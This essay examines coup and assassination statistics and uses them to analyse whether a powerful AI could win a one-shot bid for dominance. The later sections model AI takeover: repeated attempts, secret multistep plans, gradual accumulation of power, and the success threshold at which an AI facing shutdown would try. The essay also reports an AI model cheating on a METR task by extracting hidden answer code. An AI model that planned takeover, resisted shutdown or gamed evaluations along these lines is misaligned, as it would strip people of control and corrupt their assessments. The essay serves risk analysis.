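The newest entry in Powell and Thyne's data is an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) cites state media reports that hundreds of disaffected soldiers fought for hours before forces loyal to the military ruler, Abdourahamane Tchiani, retook the airbase.

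### When every officer wants to join the winner

In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh uses 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 to explain why some coups succeed and others fail. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player does best by making the same choice as the others, as when drivers choose which side of the road to drive on.

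In Singh's account, an officer who has to choose a side cares most about which side will win. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that people on the ground can rarely tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. If an officer would gain as much by backing the winner as he would lose by backing the loser, he should join whichever side he thinks is more likely to win. News that raises the coup's chances from 45% to 55% would then change his mind.

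This game has two equilibria, one in which every officer joins the coup and one in which every officer stays loyal, because no officer gains by being the only one to switch sides. The same army could therefore end up on either side, depending on what its officers expect of each other.

In a model like the one the sociologist Mark Granovetter used to explain riots, a coup's outcome can depend on one person. Suppose the plotters control one unit, and ten other commanders are watching. The first will join once he sees one unit in revolt, the second once he sees two, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for ten. The plotters' unit brings in the first commander, those two units bring in the second, and eventually the whole army joins. But if the first commander is slightly more cautious and waits for two units, nobody joins and the coup fails.

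Small accidents, such as a late message or a commander who happens to be away, could have the same effect. This luck doesn't average out over the other commanders' decisions as it would over many hands of poker, because each commander responds to what the earlier ones did.

Skill can also matter in this example. Plotters who start with two units succeed even if the first commander is cautious. They also succeed if they have one unit and convince him that they have two, because he then joins and they really do have two. Singh calls this "making a fact". A bluff in poker can't do this, because it doesn't change the bluffer's cards. According to a review of Singh's book in Australian Outlook, successful plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected.

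What officers think other officers know also matters. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Many officers may privately doubt a coup will succeed, but they can act on that doubt more safely once they know others share it.

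Singh discusses the Soviet coup of 1991, whose plotters included several of the country's most powerful officials. On the first day, the hands of their nominal leader, Gennady Yanayev, trembled at a televised press conference. That evening, the state news showed Boris Yeltsin denouncing the coup from the top of a tank. Viewers could see that the plotters were not fully in control, and they knew that millions of others had seen it too.

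Singh found that coups succeeded more often when senior officers led them and when the plotters appeared to be in control. The finding about rank is stronger evidence because rank is known before the attempt begins, whereas it is harder to judge fairly whether plotters appeared in control once everyone knows who won.

A coup's outcome can also depend on people other than the army's officers. Russia claimed that its Africa Corps helped defeat the attempt in Niger, according to allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026). If so, the plotters faced foreign troops who may have had less reason than the army's own officers to wait and see which side was winning.

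### What a success rate near one half can hide

If every coup attempt were a coin toss, about half would succeed. About half would also succeed if half of all attempts had a 90% chance and the rest had a 10% chance, so the overall success rate can't show which is the case. In the second case, someone who could tell the two kinds of attempt apart would predict the result correctly nine times in ten. Singh's finding about rank suggests that real attempts are at least partly a mixture, so some plotters could have known that their chances were much better or worse than even.

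Plotters also choose when to act. *Coups and regimes* argues that the expected chance of success strongly influences whether anyone attempts a coup, so it models the decision to try and the result together. Officers who expect to fail usually wait, so actual attempts probably succeed more often than attempts by a typical group of officers on a random day would.

Some of the easiest cases are missing too, because a strong enough army may get what it wants without a coup. In 1959, military pressure forced the cabinet of Argentina's president, Arturo Frondizi, to resign. Powell and Thyne don't count this as a coup attempt because Frondizi stayed in office. As with wars, the attempts that remain are probably those whose outcomes were more uncertain.

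Plots that never become open attempts leave a larger gap in the data. Powell and Thyne exclude them because newspapers often miss them and governments invent or exaggerate plots to justify repression. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, but nobody can tell whether the officers would have carried it out.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois does include conspiracies. It also defines coups more broadly, counting some attempts by rebels and by leaders who extend their own power. The table shows how much the success rate depends on what researchers count.

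| Data | Successes | Events counted | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, 1950–2010 | 227 | 457 | 50% |
| Cline Center, 1945–early 2026, without conspiracies | 472 | 880 | 54% |
| Cline Center, 1945–early 2026, with conspiracies | 472 | 1,161 | 41% |

Even 41% is probably too high for someone who is only starting to plan a coup. Plotters who give up early have good reason to keep quiet, so many abandoned plots leave no record. Governments may have invented some of the recorded conspiracies, which would bias the figure downward, but probably by less.

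Researchers are also more likely to miss failed attempts than successful ones, because a change of leader is hard to overlook. An earlier version of the Cline Center's data contained 1,000 events, including 443 successes. The current version has 161 more events but only 29 more successes. Many of the additions came from other researchers' lists, including 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

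Powell and Thyne tested for reporting bias by checking whether alleged coups for which they could find no evidence were more common in particular regions or periods. They found no significant differences. That is mildly reassuring, but the test covers only events that appeared on an earlier list, so it can't detect failed attempts that nobody recorded.

The 457 attempts are not independent trials either. They took place in only 94 countries, and the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports Singh's finding that a successful coup makes another attempt more likely. If attempts in the same country tend to have similar outcomes, the usual standard error of 2.3 percentage points for the success rate is too small.

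Plotters in the data still often fail, even when they hold positions inside the state and can choose their moment. Some of the 230 who failed must have misjudged their chances. Others, like some governments that start wars, may have known the odds were poor but thought waiting would be worse.

### Attempts on leaders' lives

In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken found 298 publicly reported assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, in which 59 leaders died. Few of these attempts are also in the coup data, because Powell and Thyne count an assassination attempt only if it was part of a wider conspiracy within the state to take power.

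To learn how a leader's death changes a country, the economists Jones and Olken compared successful assassination attempts with failed ones. They argued that chance often determined whether the leader survived. Comparing countries where an assassin killed the leader with all other countries would be misleading, because assassins may be more likely to strike during a crisis that would have changed the country anyway.

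In November 1939, for example, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. He had finished early because fog had made him change his travel plans. The fog had nothing to do with the strength of his government or the direction of German politics.

Jones and Olken claim that, once an attack is under way, its success is unrelated to the other things that would affect the country's future. An outcome can be "close to random" in this sense without having a 50% chance of success, just as a die roll is random even though a six comes up only one time in six.

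They tested this by checking whether political and economic conditions before an attack predicted whether the leader would die. They found no clear relationship with the conditions they could measure. The type of weapon did predict the result, so they accounted for it in their comparisons.

This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. With only 59 deaths, the test could miss fairly large differences. For a characteristic shared by half the countries, such as having an autocratic government, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 7 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real difference of 10 points. The quality of a leader's security, which is hard to measure, could also affect the result.

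The test also doesn't show that attackers' skill is unimportant. It is consistent with some attackers having had a much better chance than others, as long as the better ones were not concentrated in countries that were about to change anyway. A result can be close to random for a historian studying its consequences and still be partly predictable for the people involved.

Jones and Olken found that successful assassinations of autocrats led, on average, to lasting moves towards democracy, and that assassinations also affected the intensity of small conflicts. But killing a leader is only one way to remove them, and it doesn't put the assassin in power.

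### Insiders who wanted one country

All these plotters and assassins were human, and the coup leaders had advantages that an outsider would lack. By Powell and Thyne's definition, they already belonged to the state, and many were senior officers with troops under their command. Even so, Mamadou Dia, then prime minister of Senegal, failed in his 1962 coup attempt because he couldn't win enough support in the army.

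Coup leaders were also trying to take over one country, usually one with an army, police and civil service that could keep working under a new leader. Winning over that country's army gave them no control over the armies of other countries. The success rate of coups is therefore weak evidence of whether an attempt to control several states at once would succeed.

Even within one country, holding power for a week is much easier than keeping it for years. Tchiani took power in Niger in 2023, and three years later his own soldiers were fighting his forces across the capital, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

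## What chance and hidden information mean for a one-shot bid for dominance

A one-shot bid for dominance aims at more than a coup does. Whoever makes it wants lasting control over every rival, and if it fails there is no second try. Some people fear that an AI far more intelligent than any human will one day make such a bid. The results from poker and backgammon suggest a reply:

1. Where chance and hidden information matter, greater skill gives only a small edge in each contest.
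2. Wars and seizures of power are contests of this kind.
3. An AI bidding for lasting dominance would get only one try.
4. So even an AI far more capable than people could not count on winning.
5. An AI that understood this might decide not to try.

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, Hoel (2021) makes a similar argument about an AI a hundred times smarter than a person at every kind of problem. He compares taking over the world to a strategy game in which one player starts with almost nothing and everyone else starts with the whole map. He thinks that no strategy wins this game consistently and that a superintelligence would be smart enough to know it.

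Hoel's examples are mostly about bad starting positions, though he also mentions luck. He points out that he could beat a superintelligence at chess if it had only its king and pawns. He also guesses that great StarCraft players would consistently beat a superintelligence that started 30 seconds late. The AI in the chess example loses because it has too few pieces, so the example doesn't apply to an AI that starts with plenty of money, computers and human helpers. One reader replied to Hoel that people were more likely to give an AI control than to lose control in a fight.

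In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman rely more on unpredictability. A good weather model easily beats a crude one at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but its advantage shrinks for days further ahead. They expect a better strategist's advantage to shrink in the same way as plans get longer, because the world is chaotic and people are hard to predict. They think AI will have its greatest advantage in work that someone can check when it is finished, such as a computer program or a bridge design. An AI with long-term plans would then face people with powerful AI tools of their own.

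They support this with test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. If quick reasoning were the key to long-term decisions, they argue, the executives should have scored much higher. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the data include nobody far beyond the human range and many things besides quick reasoning help people become executives.

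A reader objected that an AI needs only one strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every strategy fails. But the AI would also have to know in advance which strategy works, which is hard in an unpredictable world. A reader of Hoel's essay suggested that the AI could avoid this problem by choosing a plan that works whatever the conditions, just as a farmer with good irrigation doesn't need to forecast the rain.

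### How large the edge could be

Libratus would have been ahead after only about 54% of 100-hand sessions, but its opponents were among the best in the world at that form of poker. Luck matters far less against a much weaker player. The program Slumbot could lose at least 4.02 big blinds a hand to an opponent that knew its strategy. If results varied by 20 big blinds a hand, that opponent would have about a 98% chance of being ahead after 100 hands, by the square-root rule.

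Nobody knows whether human institutions are more like Libratus's opponents or more like Slumbot. People have fought wars for thousands of years, but never against an opponent that could search systematically for their weaknesses.

A capable enough side may also be able to see what its opponent is hiding. In the Fergusons' betting game, suppose Player II secretly sees Player I's card. She folds whenever he has the winning card and calls whenever he bluffs, so he does best to stop bluffing. She then gains 33 cents a hand on average instead of breaking even, and would almost certainly be ahead after 100 hands.

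On a single hand, though, seeing the card helps her much less. Her chance of winning rises only from 58% to 67%, because Player I still draws the winning card a third of the time. Similarly, an AI that could read every message its opponents sent would know far more than they did, but it could still be unlucky in events that nobody controls.

### One bid, many decisions

A bid for dominance happens once, but it would take far more decisions than a single hand of poker. Barak and Edelman suggest that it might involve setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. Each of these would require thousands of decisions.

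If good results can offset bad ones, having many decisions helps the better side, just as playing many hands helps the better poker player. But if every step of a plan has to work, adding steps makes the plan more likely to fail. With 20 independent steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the chance of overall success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

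| What a plan with 20 steps needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All 20 steps to work | 36% |
| All 20 to work, with an independent backup for each | 95% |
| Any 15 of the 20 to work | over 99.9% |

With a backup, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. A capable planner would add backups and avoid long chains of steps. It could also change the plan as it learned more, and drop it if an early step went badly and no one had noticed yet.

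Backups help less when they can fail for the same reason. If there is a one in ten chance that the whole plan rests on a false belief about how an army will react, no number of backups can raise its chance of success above 90%. But shared causes can help a plan that has no backups and needs every step to succeed. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of success, and the same conditions tend to make them succeed or fail together, the chance that they all succeed is between 36% and 95%.

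If a plan must stay secret, discovery at any step can ruin it, even if the plan is otherwise flexible. If each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of giving the plan away, there is a 64% chance that someone will discover it, however well the steps go. Extra backups may raise that chance, because each is one more thing to hide.

### How often AI systems succeed at one attempt

The best-known measurements of AI reliability on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It gives them tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts a system will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it predicts the system will succeed four times in five. Both horizons are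 measured in the human expert's time, and the system itself usually takes much less.

When a model must succeed more often, the tasks it can handle are much shorter. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. METR fits a curve in which the log odds of success fall linearly with the log of task length. If that curve held beyond the two published points, GPT-5 would succeed on 95% of tasks that take about four minutes and 99% of tasks that take about half a minute.

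That extrapolation is only a rough guide, because METR can't measure such high reliability. In a note for METR (2026), one of its researchers estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. He adds that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, since METR fits both with the same simple curve.

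Newer systems do much better. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours on METR's 80% chart in early 2026. The day METR added this model to its page, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

The figures are uncertain even below that limit. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every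 version of that analysis.

Cheating makes the measurements even harder. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs with cheating.

A 50% success rate can also be an average over tasks with very different chances of success, as it can be for coups. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A system that knew which tasks it was able to do could build a plan from those and be much more reliable than its average. If it didn't know, trying a task again often wouldn't help.

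METR's tasks are also easier in some ways than the steps of a bid for dominance. They are self-contained, software can check the answers, and no person responds to what the system does. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a broader set of METR tests. AI systems kept improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers, but when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, relaying MIT Technology Review).

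These results partly support Barak and Edelman, who expected AI to do best at work that people can check. But they also wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, had very limited success outside games and similar settings. It has since driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics.

Success rates are lower in everyday research than on METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's own coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam calculates that AI systems reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests.

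The 9 and 16 minutes are far below the 4 hours on METR's chart, but the comparison is rough. The companies used different models and tasks, and Naam notes that METR's hired testers might take up to ten times as long as an expert who already knows the project.

People fail at long tasks too, so a fixed success rate such as 80% may be the wrong standard for comparing AI with human rivals. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks at which a model is more reliable than the human testers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for horizons set at a 50% success rate over the same period. The testers are a poor benchmark, though, because METR's researcher says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

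On this evidence, current systems could not reliably complete a long chain of difficult steps without a mistake. But the argument is about a far more capable AI, and the success rate of OpenAI's agents on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% in seven months.

### If a failed bid is not the last

An AI that could survive its failures could try more than once. With a 10% chance of success each time, ten independent tries give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), though detection can sharply reduce that chance.

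| Share of failures that end the series | Chance of success within ten tries |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| One in ten | 46% |
| Half | 18% |
| All | 10% |

Whether an AI could survive a failed attempt probably depends on what it tried. Its operators might treat a failed attempt to get extra computing time as a bug, but they would probably shut the AI down if it openly attacked an army. People also learn from failed attempts and can fix the weakness the AI used, so its chances might fall with each try. The AI could learn too, if some copy of it kept a record of what went wrong.

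The attempts need not all come from one system. If ten different AIs each made one attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would again be 65%, even if people shut down every AI that failed. The defenders' risk depends on the total number of attempts, so a deterrent that acts on each AI separately would have to stop nearly all of them from trying.

### Small bets and bold bets

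A stronger side can also choose how much to leave to luck. In their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who needs to reach a target sum before running out of money. They proved that when bets pay even money and the odds are against the gambler, the best strategy is bold play, which means staking everything on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. When the odds favour the gambler, the smallest possible bets are best, provided there is time to make enough of them.

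Suppose the gambler has $25 and needs $100. With bold play, she bets $25 and then $50, and she needs to win both bets.

| Chance of winning each bet | Betting $1 at a time | Bold play |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 99.3% | 30% |
| 45% | about 1 in 3.5 million | 20% |

Many small bets favor whoever has the edge, because luck matters less as the number of bets grows, as in the square-root rule. If the casino has the edge, making many small bets ruins the gambler. Bold play keeps the number of bets low, so luck has more influence on the result.

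Weak poker players use the same idea against strong ones by going all in before any shared cards appear. The strong player can then only call or fold, and cannot use her skill in the later betting rounds. If she calls, the cards decide the hand. Even a pair of aces, the best starting hand, beats two random cards only about 85% of the time. She can fold and wait for a good hand, but a weak player who goes all in often enough keeps collecting the forced bets while she waits.

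An AI that was much stronger than its rivals would therefore have good reason to avoid staking everything on one gamble. It could gain money, allies and influence in small steps, none of which would ruin it if it failed. Admiral Jellicoe followed similar reasoning at Jutland in 1916, when he turned the larger British fleet away from a German torpedo attack rather than risk heavy losses. The better the AI's chances in each small contest, the less it would need anything like a coup, and the weaker the premise that it gets only one try.

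A casino doesn't change the odds when a gambler starts to win, but people who saw an AI steadily gaining power might restrict it or join forces against it, which could turn the odds against it. Gaining power gradually also takes time, so if an AI expected its developers to replace it with a newer model within months, a bold attempt might be the only kind it could make. A sudden grab for power is therefore more likely to come from an AI that is weak or in a hurry than from a strong, patient one.

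### The chance at which a gamble is worth taking

An AI that couldn't count on winning might still try. Let W be the value it places on winning, F the value of failing and N the value of not trying. If its chance of success is p, trying is worth pW + (1 − p)F on average. Trying is better than not trying when this is greater than N, which means when p is greater than:

p* = (N − F) / (W − F)

With N = −1, F = −2 and W = 2, this gives the 25% threshold for accepting a double in backgammon.

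The table applies the formula to four imaginary AIs, using an arbitrary scale on which winning is always worth 100.

| Situation | Value of failing | Value of not trying | Threshold, p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already gets most of what it wants | 0 | 95 | 95% |
| It gets a fair amount of what it wants | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| It expects its developers to shut it down soon | 0 | 2 | 2% |
| It expects shutdown, and failing would be far worse | −100 | 2 | 51% |

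An AI in the first row would not act even if it were fairly sure of winning. An AI in the third row would act on a one in thirty chance because it has almost nothing to lose, so luck could make its success very unlikely without deterring it. An AI that always wants more resources would also act on a very low chance. If controlling the world were worth a thousand times as much to it as its present share, and failing were worth nothing, it would try at any chance above 0.1%.

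Whether an AI that could not count on winning would still try therefore depends mainly on what it wants and what it has to lose. Barak and Edelman list three ways of dealing with bad actors, and each corresponds to a part of the formula. Prevention, such as secure computer systems, lowers p. Deterrence lowers F, which raises the threshold. Alignment means giving an AI values like people's, so that it has little or nothing to gain from taking over. If winning is worth no more to it than not trying, no chance of success is high enough to justify an attempt.

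An AI that expects its developers to shut it down anyway may be hard to deter. If shutdown is also the penalty for failure, F and N are nearly equal and the threshold is close to zero. Developers may find it easier to raise N, for example by promising to store old models instead of deleting them, if the AI values being stored and believes the promise.

The AI acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Suppose 100 AIs each have a true chance of 30% and a threshold of 50%, and their estimates are off by a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About two will overestimate their chances enough to try. If their errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one will try. Copies of the same model would probably make the same error, so they would tend to all try or all hold back.

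### Going to war at poor odds

Wrong estimates can also prevent a compromise. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model from political science in which two sides either divide some resources peacefully or fight for all of them. Let p be the AI's chance of winning, d the share of the resources war would destroy, and q the share the AI already has. The AI prefers war to the present situation if p(1 − d) > q. This is a special case of the threshold above, with W = 1 − d, F = 0 and N = q. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources and the AI has a tenth, it prefers war when its chance of winning is above 12.5%.

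Both sides can usually do better by making a deal than by fighting. Suppose they agree that the AI has a 50% chance of winning and that war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each expects 40% from fighting, so any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40% is better for both.

Now suppose the AI's true chance is only 20%, but it thinks the chance is 50% and people think it is 10%. The AI wants at least 40% of the resources. People expect to keep 72% by fighting (90% of the remaining four-fifths), so they will offer at most 28%. No deal satisfies both, and if the AI already has less than 40%, it will go to war even though it would lose four times out of five.

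Private information can have the same effect even if the AI judges its own chances correctly. Suppose it really has a 50% chance of success because it has found a flaw in its opponents' computer systems. If it proves this by revealing the flaw, they will fix it. If it only claims to have a secret advantage, they can't tell the claim from a bluff. A poker player with a strong hand has the same problem, but an opponent who wrongly calls loses only chips.

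Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. Tests give little idea of how an AI would do in a war, and there have been no wars between the two sides to learn from. AIs may also analyse evidence very differently from people, and many people may be too confident because they think of AI as a tool.

War can also break out when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of winning now but will have a 60% chance in a few years, nearly everything of value lies after that, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. If people fight now, they can expect to keep 64% (80% of the remaining four-fifths). If they wait, the AI will accept no less than 48% (60% of four-fifths), which leaves them at most 52%. The AI could promise to ask for less, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. People would therefore do better to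 attack first, and an AI that foresaw this might attack before they did, despite its poor odds.

Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, to reduce disagreement about the odds, and limiting how fast those capabilities grow. He also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, which would give them more to lose. He notes that his model covers only AIs roughly as powerful as people, not far stronger ones, just as it doesn't cover a person who steps on an anthill.

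### The defenders have one try too

Luck gives people a chance against a stronger AI, but it also gives a weaker AI a chance against people, as it did for BKG 9.8 against Villa. If people are the stronger side, they should want luck to matter as little as possible, which calls for many independent safeguards and enough time to correct mistakes.

The two sides may also view the same odds differently. An AI that requires a 60% chance of success would not attempt a bid with a 10% chance, but that would be an enormous risk to people who would permanently lose control if the bid succeeded. Small risks also accumulate. If the chance of a successful bid is 2% each year, the chance of at least one success over 25 years is about 40%.

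A forum post applies the poker comparison to human efforts to make AI go well. It argues that because humanity will go through the arrival of powerful AI only once, apparent short-term success or failure is weak evidence of which efforts are working. It recommends a wide range of approaches, including some that look unpromising.

The conclusion goes too far for defences that people can test separately. Engineers can attack a computer system thousands of times to see whether its protections hold, much as backgammon players use rollouts to judge a move. The conclusion is more convincing for the outcome as a whole. If the chance of disaster were 2% each year, there would be an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. If it were 5%, there would still be a 60% chance. A decade without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the yearly risk was 2% rather than 5%.
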